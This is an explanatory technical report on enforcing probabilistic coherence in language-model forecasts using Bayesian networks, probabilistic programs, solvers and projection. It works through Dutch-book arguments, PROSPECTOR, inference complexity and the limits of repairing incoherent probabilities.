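# Enforcing coherence by wrapping language models in probabilistic and logical machinery

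## Coherence and the designs meant to enforce it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by making these predictions one after another. People ask these models how likely a candidate is to win, what a set of symptoms points to, or whether a rule applies to a case, but two answers from the same model can contradict each other. One remedy is to have a formal component, such as a Bayesian network or a logic solver, compute the final answer from the model's output under fixed rules that prevent contradictions. Such a component is a *wrapper*. Anything the model supplies to it, whether a probability, a list of variables, a rule or a translation, is an *elicited input*.

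### Why separate answers clash

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of incoherence. A forecasting system gives a probability of 0.40 that a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and, when asked separately, 0.50 that the candidate will win by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the second probability should not exceed the first. The numbers are invented, but Yuan and colleagues regard such inconsistencies as normal for forecasters built on language models.

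Nothing in the usual set-up prevents a language model from stating incoherent probabilities in response to different prompts. Its next-token probabilities always sum to one, but they form a distribution over continuations of a particular prompt. A probability stated in an answer, such as "0.40", is part of the generated text. A second prompt produces a new distribution and a new answer, and no step in the process compares the probabilities stated in the two answers.

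Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for related probabilities and found that violations of the probability rules were common when the questions were in separate chats and much rarer when they were in the same chat. They conclude that the models can apply the rules but that separate chats lack a lasting common representation to apply them to. Real use often resembles the separate chats, though. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked their questions one at a time because different users' questions arrive in sessions that share no context. Even within one conversation, agreement between answers is only a tendency of the model, and no rule enforces it.

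### Coherence and consistency

Probabilities are *coherent* if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. The standard test uses bets and goes back to Bruno de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). It treats each stated probability as a price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. A *Dutch book* is a set of such bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens.

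A bettor can make the election forecaster lose money whatever the result. The bettor buys the "at least 1%" contract from the forecaster for 40 cents and sells the forecaster the "at least 5%" contract for 50 cents, which leaves the forecaster down 10 cents before the vote. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, the payouts cancel and the loss stays at 10 cents. If the candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5%, the forecaster owes a dollar and collects nothing, for a loss of $1.10. With any other result, neither contract pays and the forecaster still loses 10 cents.

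According to de Finetti's theorem, as given in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), no Dutch book exists against the stated probabilities of a finite collection of events if and only if some probability distribution over the possible outcomes matches all of those probabilities. One direction is easy to prove. If such a distribution exists, every bet priced at the stated probabilities has an expected value of zero under it, and so does any combination of those bets. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected value, so no Dutch book exists.

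The other direction is easiest to see in a picture. Write each election result as a pair of digits, the first for "won by at least 1%" and the second for "won by at least 5%", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) can occur. A distribution over results is a weighted average of these three points, so the coherent pairs of probabilities fill the triangle between them, and (0.40, 0.50) lies outside it. Whenever a point lies outside, a straight line separates it from the triangle, and the direction across that line gives the stakes of a Dutch book. (With more events the triangle becomes a solid in more dimensions, and a linear program can find the most profitable book, which gives a measure of how incoherent the numbers are.)

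The triangle exists only because someone ruled out (0, 1), a win by 5% that is not a win by 1%. A checker without this constraint would allow all four corners of the square and accept any pair of probabilities as coherent. A coherence test therefore needs the logical relations between the questions as an input, and if a language model supplies them, they can be wrong too.

The betting story should be used only as a diagnostic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that an incoherent agent loses nothing if it declines to bet, and would be sure to win if the bets were reversed. Philosophers still dispute whether the theorem shows that incoherence is irrational, but this report needs only the equivalence that a Dutch book exists exactly when the numbers cannot all belong to one distribution. Andrews and Sarkar add that the test applies to a model's responses,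 which may or may not reflect anything that counts as beliefs.

Plain statements are *logically consistent* if all of them could be true together. "She won by at least 5%" and "she did not win by at least 1%" are inconsistent. Consistency is the special case of coherence in which the speaker is certain, because giving probability 1 to every statement in a finite set is coherent exactly when some possible outcome makes them all true. Forecasting papers, including the one by Yuan and colleagues, often call both properties "consistency", but different machinery enforces each.

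### Accuracy and calibration

*Accuracy* is closeness to what is true or what happens. A common measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent, because every answer comes from one distribution, which puts all its weight on that absurd outcome. The forecaster gives a probability of 1 to a stock rising by exactly 150%, and on any ordinary day the squared error is 1, the worst possible. A bettor could get rich at these prices, but not through a Dutch book, since the bettor would break even if every stock did rise by precisely 150%.

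The same forecaster is also badly *calibrated*. Calibration means that stated confidence matches frequency, so about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Calibration and coherence can each occur without the other. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, show this with a model that always states its overall success rate as its confidence. If it gets 70% of questions right and always says 70%, its calibration on those questions is perfect. Yet it would also give 70% to each of two rival answers to the same question, for a total of 140%.

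Zhu and Griffiths (2024) note in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that probabilities exactly matching the true frequencies would also be coherent. An incoherent set must therefore contain at least one wrong number. This makes incoherence a useful warning, because it can be detected before anyone knows the outcome, but it does not identify which number is wrong. In the election case, the 0.40 may be too low, the 0.50 too high, or both.

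### How a wrapper divides the work

All wrappers share a division of labour in which the model supplies the inputs and the formal component computes the answer from them. The smallest example uses one rule of probability, known as the law of total probability. For an event $A$ and a list of cases $C_1$, $C_2$ and so on, exactly one of which must hold, the rule is:

$$P(A) = P(C_1)\,P(A \mid C_1) + P(C_2)\,P(A \mid C_2) + \dots$$

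In words, the probability of an event is the sum, over all cases, of the probability of each case times the probability of the event in that case. Suppose a model, asked outright, gives a candidate a 55% chance of winning, which is its *direct answer*. Asked about the parts separately, it gives a 50% chance of high turnout, a 60% chance of a win if turnout is high, and a 30% chance of a win if it is low. The *decomposed answer* is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 45%. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven frontier models for both kinds of answer, each number in its own call, and found gaps that varied considerably in size between models. A wrapper closes the gap by discarding the direct answer and reporting the 45%.

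Larger wrappers follow the same plan with more elaborate machinery, and four designs account for most of the work.

A **Bayesian network** is a directed graph without cycles in which every variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. Together the tables fix a *joint distribution*, which gives a probability for every combination of values. In *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the language model lists factors that bear on a decision, such as where to build a charging station, and rates sampled combinations of them on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". An algorithm fits the network's probabilities to those ratings. For a new case, the model only judges which factor values apply, and the network computes the probability. A later design, *ANCHOR* (2026), adds hidden variables to capture dependencies between factors and elicits probabilities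 for those variables as well.

**Probabilistic programs.** A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices and can be conditioned on observations, so it too defines a distribution. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a short story about a sports event, adds relevant background knowledge, and writes a small program for that story alone. A general inference algorithm then runs the program to answer questions about the story. Unlike a fixed network, the program can represent almost any structure, but the language model has to write the whole program.

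A **solver** is a program that decides whether logical formulas can all be true together, or whether one follows from others. The language model translates the problem from ordinary language into formulas (*formalization*), and the solver does the deduction. If the translation is faithful, the conclusion is as reliable as the premises.

**Constrained decoding** blocks, at each step of the model's writing, every token that would make the output break a formal rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. The model chooses among the remaining tokens. A rule might require a number to be between 0 and 1, or even require that a second number in the same output not exceed the first. It cannot enforce consistency with another conversation, and a correct format alone does little for coherence. Andrews and Sarkar accepted only answers in a set format with every probability between 0 and 1,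 repeated the question when an answer failed, and still found incoherence in all the models they tested.

### Two questions for the evidence

Each design comes with a guarantee, and two things determine what the guarantee is worth.

One limit is the set of answers that the coherence covers. Wong and colleagues call the coherence of their programs "local" because it extends only to the variables in the program. The candidate's 45% chance came from splitting the problem by turnout. If the model split it by the state of the economy instead, it might put the chance of a good economy at 60%, with a 70% chance of winning in that case and 40% otherwise, which comes to 58%. Each calculation is coherent within its own decomposition, yet the two results differ by 13 points. Adding questions can expose more incoherence but can't remove any, so a system that looks coherent on a few questions may fail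 on a longer list.

The wrapper also relies on numbers and assumptions that it does not check. If the stock forecaster had supplied the numbers for a Bayesian network, the network would have correctly computed from them that a 150% rise was certain. Feng and colleagues assume that the model's list of factors is complete and that the factors are independent of one another given the situation, and the calculation would not detect a failure of either assumption.

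| Design | Where the guarantee holds | Elicited inputs it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | All probabilities computed from one network | The variables and arrows, the numbers, the match between a case and the variables |
| Probabilistic program | All queries to one program, if inference is exact | The program itself and the translation of the observations |
| Solver | Whatever follows from one consistent set of formulas | The translation and any premises the model adds |
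| Constrained decoding | The form of one output | All content that the rule leaves open |

A proof can establish what a design guarantees for every input that meets its assumptions, but it cannot establish whether a real model's inputs meet them. Measurements of the model's own judgments show how much incoherence there is to remove, and this amount may be shrinking for some tasks. Filbry and colleagues suggest that strict wrappers for updating beliefs may no longer be necessary for models that reason at length before answering, but the researchers would still keep an explicit record of the model's beliefs so that separate conversations agree.

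Controlled experiments test whether enforced coherence also improves accuracy by running the same model on the same questions with and without the wrapper. They are easy to get wrong because many wrappers call the model repeatedly, and averaging repeated answers can improve a forecast by itself. A fair comparison therefore gives the model extra calls without the wrapper too. Yuan and colleagues included such a control, an average over ten runs, when they tested their own method for reconciling forecasts. Systems in use can show what breaks when the inputs come from real users and how much the extra machinery costs to run, but there is rarely a version without the wrapper to compare them with.

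## What can be proved about Bayesian networks and probabilistic programs

A Bayesian network gives coherent answers even when the probabilities in it are inaccurate. The proof is short, and it also explains how putting a language model's judgments into the network can hide the model's contradictions.

### Why any set of tables will do

In a Bayesian network, each row of a variable's table covers one combination of values of the variable's *parents* (the variables with arrows pointing to it) and lists the probabilities of the variable's own values in that case. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete state of affairs:

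$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

If no entry is negative and every row sums to one, the products form a joint distribution. They can't be negative, so it remains to show that they sum to one. Because the graph has no cycles, the variables can be ordered so that every parent comes before its children. The last variable has no children, so it appears in only one factor, and summing over its values gives the sum of a row, which is 1. This removes the variable from the product, and repeating the step back to the first variable leaves a total of 1. The joint distribution is unique because the formula fixes the probability of every combination of values.

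The original numbers also come back out. As Pearl (2013), in *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning*, a 1985 paper reissued online, points out, the conditional probabilities computed from this product are the ones that went into the tables. (The exception is a row for a combination of parents that has probability zero, which no calculation ever uses.)

Take a commuter and some invented numbers. A language model gives a 0.3 chance of rain, a 0.8 chance that the commuter is late if it rains, and a 0.2 chance of lateness if it does not. With an arrow from rain to lateness, the network gives:

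$$P(\text{late}) = 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.38$$

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{late}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

The three inputs could not have contradicted one another. Two yes-or-no variables have four combinations, whose probabilities must sum to one, so three numbers determine the distribution. The network needs exactly three, and each can be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other two are. The inputs to any Bayesian network are consistent in the same way, because building one never requires the same piece of information twice.

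With more variables, the network needs far fewer numbers than the full distribution contains. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,023 free probabilities, but if every variable after the first has a single parent, 19 numbers fill the tables. Independence assumptions determine the rest. In Pearl's account, each variable is independent of its grandparents and siblings once the values of its parents are known. Suppose the commuter's network gets a third variable, carrying an umbrella, with an arrow from rain and none to or from lateness. The network now assumes that, once the weather is known, carrying an umbrella gives no information about lateness. If asked, the same language model might output that people who carry umbrellas plan ahead and tend to be punctual. The tables have no entry for that judgment, so it never produces an inconsistency in the network.

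### One model, two networks

Now suppose someone asks the same model the commuter questions in reverse. Its direct answers, again invented, are a 0.30 chance of being late, a 0.50 chance that it rained if the commuter was late, and a 0.25 chance that it rained if the commuter was on time. These three numbers specify a network whose arrow runs from lateness to rain. In this reverse network, the chance of rain is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 0.325, and the chance of lateness given rain is (0.30 × 0.50) / 0.325, or about 0.46.

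| Probability | Forward network (rain → late) | Reverse network (late → rain) |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.30 (input) | 0.325 |
| Late | 0.38 | 0.30 (input) |
| Late, if it rains | 0.80 (input) | 0.46 |
| Late, if it is dry | 0.20 (input) | 0.22 |
| Rain, if late | 0.63 | 0.50 (input) |
| Rain, if on time | 0.10 | 0.25 (input) |

Each column is coherent, but the two columns differ in every row. On a rainy morning, one network gives the commuter an 80% chance of being late and the other gives 46%.

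The two columns differ because the model's six answers contradict each other, not because of the direction of the arrow. As *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) remarks, every distribution factorizes along every ordering of its variables, provided that each variable has all the earlier ones as parents, so the columns would be identical if one distribution had produced all six answers. Each network uses three of the answers and omits the three that would reveal the contradiction.

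No Dutch book exists against either network alone, but a bettor who can trade with both can make a guaranteed profit. The bettor buys the $1 contract on lateness at the reverse network's price of 30 cents, sells it at the forward network's price of 38 cents, and keeps 8 cents whatever happens. A company that answered some users from one network and some from the other would be on the losing side of that trade. BIRD and ANCHOR have the same weakness whenever the language model also answers questions outside the network.

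Collecting more numbers than a network's tables need can expose inconsistent judgments. *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* (2013), first published in 1995, proposes letting human experts state whatever they are willing to state about a network, including rough comparisons. These statements may conflict because one expert is inconsistent or because several disagree, and the paper reports that detecting such conflicts is quite straightforward. Resolving them is harder. The plan was to rank the statements by how robust they seemed and suggest the least robust for revision, but probability theory does not determine which statements are robust.

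### PROSPECTOR and its redundant numbers

Designers of expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists, faced this problem in the 1970s. PROSPECTOR, a system for mineral exploration, took a prior probability for every proposition and two multipliers for every link from a piece of evidence to a conclusion. It multiplied the odds of the conclusion by the first if the evidence was true and by the second if it was false. A single link therefore had four numbers (two priors and two multipliers), but three were enough to fix the distribution, so the four could contradict one another. Quinlan (1982), in *INFERNO*, judged such inconsistency "almost inevitable".

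In the commuter example, suppose an expert gives the forward network's three numbers, which imply a 0.38 chance of being late, but also puts that chance at 0.30. A weather report then arrives that leaves the chance of rain at 0.3. A system that applied the law of total probability would raise the chance of lateness from 0.30 to 0.38, even though the chance of rain had not changed.

The method behind PROSPECTOR came from Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976), in *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, who expected such trouble and included modifications to deal with the "inconsistencies usually found in collections of subjective statements". PROSPECTOR interpolated. Write $E$ for the evidence, $C$ for the conclusion and $p$ for the new probability of the evidence. The updated probability of the conclusion is then:

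$$P'(C)=\begin{cases}P(C\mid \text{not }E)+\dfrac{P(C)-P(C\mid \text{not }E)}{P(E)}\;p & \text{if } p\le P(E)\\[2ex] P(C)+\dfrac{P(C\mid E)-P(C)}{1-P(E)}\;\bigl(p-P(E)\bigr) & \text{if } p> P(E)\end{cases}$$

On a graph, this interpolation is two straight segments that meet at the prior. For the commuter, the chance of lateness rises from 0.20 when rain is impossible, to 0.30 when the chance of rain is 0.3, to 0.80 when rain is certain. An unchanged forecast now leaves the chance of lateness unchanged, so the unexplained jump is gone. But the four numbers still contradict one another, because coherent numbers would put all three points on one straight line. If the chance of rain rises to 0.65, the interpolation gives 0.55 where the law of total probability gives 0.59. Quinlan called the scheme "a way of living with inconsistency", which seems fair.

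The designers had a practical reason to accept this, since they built expert systems from if-then rules that they could add or remove one at a time. Shafer wrote in 1985 that a Bayesian design, by contrast, "specifies very rigidly just what probability judgments it requires" (*Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, Shafer 2013). He describes PROSPECTOR's rules as a compromise between the two approaches.

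The compromise reduced accuracy even when the inputs were perfect. In a 1980s test reported in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues (2013) generated 800 small networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, and fed PROSPECTOR's formulas the true probabilities. They set aside the networks with counterintuitive patterns, where errors often exceeded 0.50, and kept 139. Across 3,475 test cases, the average error was only 0.014 when the two pieces of evidence were independent and 0.022 when they were associated. The largest error in each network averaged 0.055 and 0.083 respectively. Errors grew with the strength of the connection between evidence and conclusion, so PROSPECTOR was "most accurate in trivial cases in which uncertain inference is unnecessary". Exact calculation in a Bayesian network adds no error of this sort, so any errors in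 its answers come from the network's probability tables or arrows.

Quinlan's own system, INFERNO, accepted redundant information and checked it for contradictions. It kept a lower bound on the probability of each proposition and another on the probability of its negation, and reported a contradiction when the two summed to more than one. It assumed no relationships between propositions except those the user asserted.

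INFERNO's conclusions were weaker as a result, and it could miss some contradictions. When the forward network's numbers are entered as simple implications, rain alone makes the chance of lateness at least 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. Dry weather alone makes the chance of punctuality at least 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, so the chance of lateness is at most 0.44. INFERNO's rule for implications handles each link separately and does not combine them to narrow this range. It therefore accepts the expert's extra figure of 0.30, although only 0.38 is coherent with the other numbers. Quinlan acknowledges that the bounds are correct but not always the tightest possible. Finding no contradiction therefore shows coherence only if the checker considers all the constraints together.

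### What a probabilistic program denotes

A probabilistic program can express the forward network in two lines, where `flip(0.3)` comes out true with probability 0.3:

```
rain = flip(0.3)
late = flip(0.8) if rain else flip(0.2)
```

*Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2008) defines exactly what such code means. Church is a programming language for probabilistic models. Each run of a program has a history, the record of the steps it took and the values they returned. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its random choices, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that return it. The commuter program has four histories, with probabilities 0.24, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.56, exactly the probabilities that the forward network gives.

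The proof that probabilistic programs are coherent closely resembles the one for networks. A program's possible runs form a tree that branches at every random choice. The probabilities on the branches below each choice sum to one, just as a row of a network's probability table does, so the probabilities of the runs that finish can't sum to more than one. They can sum to less, because a program might never stop. For example, if a procedure stops immediately with probability 0.4 and otherwise calls itself twice, the chance $q$ that it ever finishes is the smaller solution of $q = 0.4 + 0.6q^2$. That is two-thirds, so a third of the probability is assigned to no answer. Goodman and colleagues therefore require that a program stop with probability one. A Bayesian network needs no such condition because its list of variables is finite and fixed in advance.

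Conditioning on an observation means discarding every history in which the observation is false and rescaling the rest to sum to one. If the commuter was late, the histories with probabilities 0.24 and 0.14 remain, and the chance of rain is 0.24 / 0.38, or 0.63, as before. Goodman and colleagues prove that the result is well defined if the program and the code that checks the observation both stop with probability one and the observation has a positive probability. A language model can break the last condition by writing a program in which the commuter is never late. If a user then reports a late arrival, no histories remain and the program cannot return an answer, a failure that is easy to notice.

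Other mistakes leave the answers coherent but wrong. In Church, calling the same random procedure twice makes two independent draws, unless the programmer stores the first result for reuse (*memoization*). Suppose a program calls a weather procedure once to decide whether the commuter is late and again to answer a question about rain. Because the two draws are independent, learning that the commuter was late would leave the chance of rain at 0.3, when it should rise to 0.63. Every answer still comes from one distribution, so no coherence test would detect the bug.

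### A new program for every question

A program's coherence is local, or *closed-world*, because it covers only the variables in the program. If the commuter program has no variable for strikes, it can't take news of a rail strike into account.

The Model Synthesis Architecture, in which a language model writes a fresh program for each problem, is an answer to this difficulty. Wong and colleagues start from an ideal reasoner who would answer a question using all of its background knowledge, which they regard as far too costly. Their system replaces that knowledge with a relevant part of it, and then replaces the relevant part with a small program. With $A$ for the answer, $\tau$ for the problem, $K$ for all the background knowledge, $K'$ for the relevant part and $M$ for the program, the chain is:

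$$P(A\mid\tau,K)\;\approx\;P(A\mid\tau,K')\;\approx\;P(A\mid M)$$

The coherence theorem applies only to the last term. Both approximations depend on what the language model chooses as relevant, so two programs can disagree even about a variable they share, such as rain.

If two programs assign the same joint distribution to the variables they share, some joint distribution over all their variables fits both. One way to build it is to assume that, given the shared variables, the remaining variables in one program are independent of those in the other. With three programs, agreement between each pair may not be enough. Suppose one program gives rain and lateness a 50% chance each and has them always occur together. A second does the same for lateness and a missed meeting. A third gives rain and the missed meeting a 50% chance each but has them never occur together. Each pair of programs agrees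 about the one variable it shares, yet no joint distribution fits all three, because the first two imply that rain always comes with a missed meeting and the third rules that out.

Coherence across many questions therefore requires either one persistent model or a check that covers all the programs at once. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) describes a design closer to a persistent model. The design translates the sentences of a conversation into code that updates or queries a shared model of the situation, so coherence extends as far as that model does.

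A system's choices can be coherent in the same conditional sense if it adds a table of utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is) and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The utilities are then one more elicited input. The 1980s paper *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 2022) shows that exact and approximate algorithms for Bayesian networks can also solve such decision problems.

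### The cost of exact answers

Guaranteed coherence is of little use if the calculation takes too long. The simplest method lists every combination of values, which is feasible for a dozen yes-or-no variables (4,096 combinations) but not for a hundred (about $10^{30}$). Better algorithms exploit missing arrows, but none is fast on every network. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that was fast on every network could be used to quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

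Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the result holds because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle consists of $n$ statements and a list of conditions on them, and solving it means finding out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. In the network, each statement has a variable that is true with probability one half. Each condition also has a variable, with a table of zeros and ones that makes it true exactly when the condition holds. A chain of further variables ends in one that is true only if all the conditions hold. The probability that this final variable is true equals the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. Finding out whether that probability is above zero solves the puzzle, and computing it exactly counts the solutions, which complexity theorists believe is even harder.

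As Huggins recounts, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating conditional probabilities in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, whether the permitted error is a fixed amount or a fixed proportion. Randomized algorithms cannot do it efficiently either, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

These results concern the worst case, and two kinds of network avoid it. Pearl showed that passing messages along the arrows gives exact answers quickly when at most one path joins any two variables and no variable has too many parents. Dagum and Luby found a fast randomized approximation for networks without extreme probabilities. Their condition limits the ratio between the largest and smallest probabilities that a variable's parents can give to any one of its values. In the forward network that ratio is 4. If the chance of lateness in dry weather were 0.001,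 the ratio would be 800, and if that chance were zero, the ratio would have no limit.

The hard cases for inference come from probabilities near zero or one, which let a network imitate logic. A language model makes such cases more likely when it fills probability tables with zeros and ones or writes programs full of strict conditions. But exact inference usually takes little computation on the small networks that a model can fill in with a few dozen answers.

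### What survives approximation

Larger programs usually need approximate inference, and whether the answers stay coherent depends on how the system approximates. Suppose it runs the commuter program 1,000 times, stores the results, and answers every question by counting among the stored runs. The proportions in a fixed set of runs form a probability distribution, so the answers are all coherent, but they are no longer exact. The estimated chance of lateness will typically fall within 3 percentage points of 0.38, and any independence the program assumes will hold only roughly among the runs. If the system instead fits a simpler distribution to the program and answers every question from that, the answers are coherent for the same reason, but they can be further off.

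Rare observations are harder to handle. If an observation has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 stored runs will match it, and the system will have nothing to count.

The guarantee no longer holds if the system uses fresh runs of the program for each question. Suppose a program gives a 0.30 chance of being at least five minutes late and a 0.29 chance of being at least ten minutes late. If the system estimates each chance from a separate set of 100 runs, the longer delay will come out as more likely about four times in ten. The user then receives an impossible pair of probabilities, even though the program is coherent.

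Message-passing can also fail on a network with loops, where more than one path joins some pair of variables. Pearl warned that messages passed as if there were no loops can circulate indefinitely and will probably not settle into a coherent state.

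## What can be proved about correcting incoherent probabilities

A system can deliberately ask a language model overlapping questions, measure how badly the answers conflict, and replace them with the nearest coherent ones (*projection*). A Bayesian network, by contrast, avoids overlapping questions. Projection has a theorem about accuracy as well as coherence, but the accuracy result concerns the total error over all the questions, so a repair can still make an individual forecast worse.

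### Measuring a contradiction

Andrews and Sarkar asked language models about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one particularly incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so the third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833.

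To check such answers, a program needs a list of what could happen. The *atoms* are the finest outcomes that the events distinguish. Here there are three, because the return can fall in the lower range, in the upper range or outside both. The *incidence matrix* $M$ has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with a 1 wherever the event happens in that atom:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

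If $\pi$ lists the probabilities of the atoms, $M\pi$ lists the probabilities of the events. The stated probabilities $p$ are therefore coherent exactly when some distribution $\pi$ gives $M\pi = p$.

A bettor who stakes $b_i$ on event $i$ at the stated price gains $b_i(M_{ij}-p_i)$ if atom $j$ occurs, and a negative stake means selling the contract. The largest profit $t$ that the bettor can guarantee is the solution of a linear program:

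$$\max_{b,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)\ge t\ \text{ for every atom } j,\qquad \sum_i |b_i|\le 1$$

The last condition caps the total stake at one dollar. Without it, anyone who found a Dutch book could make the profit as large as they liked by raising the stakes.

In the stock case, the best plan uses contracts that each pay a third of a dollar if their event happens. The bettor buys the two narrow contracts for 26.11 cents in total and sells the wide one for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel in every atom, so the bettor keeps 1.11 cents whatever the stock does.

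Every linear program has a companion, its *dual*, with the same optimal value. The dual of this one measures a distance:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_i\;\bigl|(M\pi)_i-p_i\bigr|$$

Its solution is the coherent set of probabilities that minimizes the largest change to any single answer. Changes to the three stock answers must close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one answer must move by at least a third of that, or 0.0111. Moving all three by this amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056 after rounding.

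The largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked equals the distance between the stated probabilities and the nearest coherent set. If every stated probability is within 0.0111 of a coherent set, a one-dollar stake has an expected profit of at most 1.11 cents under the distribution that gives that set, so nobody can guarantee more. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the distance.

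In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) also keep the profit finite, but they use a market maker who moves prices against the bettor. The two measures differ most near 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 0.50 and its opposite 0.60, while another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Under the linear program, the guaranteed profit is 0.05 in both cases. On Paleka and colleagues' logarithmic scale, the second pair is more than five times as bad as the first, which makes sense if raising a 1% chance to 6% is a bigger correction than lowering 60% to 55%.

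### The projection theorem

The election forecaster gave 0.40 to a win by at least 1% and 0.50 to a win by at least 5%. If distance means the sum of the squared changes, the nearest coherent pair is 0.45 for both. The projection theorem states that this pair has a lower total squared error than the original pair in every possible outcome. (Dividing the total by the number of questions gives the Brier score.)

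De Finetti studied the squared-error case. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended the result to every continuous *proper scoring rule*, a score that forecasters optimize on average by reporting the probabilities they believe. Each such rule has its own matching distance. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) restates the theorem with its exact margin: the repair improves the total score by at least the distance between the old and new answers.

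The proof for squared error uses the earlier picture of a triangle whose corners are the possible election results. When a result occurs, the total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to that corner. Let $p$ be the stated pair, $r$ the nearest point of the triangle and $v$ any corner. The angle at $r$ between the directions to $p$ and to $v$ is at least a right angle. If it were smaller, a short step from $r$ towards $v$ would stay inside the triangle and end up closer to $p$, so $r$ would not be the nearest point. Pythagoras's theorem, extended to angles of 90 degrees or more, then gives:

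$$\lVert p-v\rVert^2\;\ge\;\lVert p-r\rVert^2+\lVert r-v\rVert^2$$

The left side is the error before the repair, and the last term is the error after it. The same argument works with any number of questions.

Conversely, if a forecast is coherent, every other forecast has at least as much squared error in at least one outcome. A forecast with less error in every outcome would also have less expected error under the distribution that produced the coherent forecast. This is impossible, because the coherent forecast has the lowest expected squared error under that distribution.

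| Result | Total error before | Total error after | "At least 5%" alone, before | "At least 5%" alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.2500 | 0.3025 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.2500 | 0.2025 |
| Any other result | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.2500 | 0.2025 |

The repair moved two numbers by 0.05 each, so it is guaranteed to lower the Brier score by at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005. For two of the three results, the score falls by no more than that. Guaranteed reductions are generally small because they never exceed the square of the Dutch-book profit, which is about 0.0001 for the stock forecasts.

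The theorem also depends on the scoring rule. Predd and colleagues give absolute error as an example of an improper score. Under absolute error, no coherent pair of probabilities beats 0.40 and 0.50 in all three outcomes, because the pair must sum to more than 0.9 to do better when both events happen and to less than 0.9 to do better when neither does.

Philosophers have used the theorem to argue that incoherence is a fault even in someone who never bets. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, a 1998 paper reissued online, Joyce (2022) argues that the Dutch book argument is too practical to justify a rule about belief and offers an argument from accuracy instead. According to *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023), de Finetti's betting test and his squared-penalty test, which measures accuracy, count the same probabilities as coherent, even when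 some of them are conditional.

Conditional probabilities, however, complicate the repair. A coherent forecaster's values for $P(A)$, $P(B\mid A)$ and $P(A\text{ and }B)$ obey the product rule, so the coherent triples form a curved surface. A straight line between two points on this surface usually leaves it, and the right-angle argument then fails. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that moving conditional answers to the nearest coherent triple will improve the score in every outcome.

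### Why a single forecast can get worse

The last two columns of the table show how the repair affects someone who cares only about whether the candidate wins by at least 5%. If the candidate wins by that much, the repair raises the squared error on that question from 0.25 to 0.3025. The total error still falls, because the error on the wider event drops by slightly more. Lowering the forecast from 0.50 to 0.45 reduces the expected squared error on the 5% question only if the true probability is below 0.475, which does not follow from the theorem.

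Projection guarantees a better total score over a group of related questions, but not a better probability for the one question a user asked. This limit matters because a system may ask the other questions only to check that one. When Yuan and colleagues tested their own method and several alternatives, including projection, they had a language model write related questions around each original one, for an average of about seven per group. Attempts to repair real forecasts have improved accuracy only a little or not reliably.

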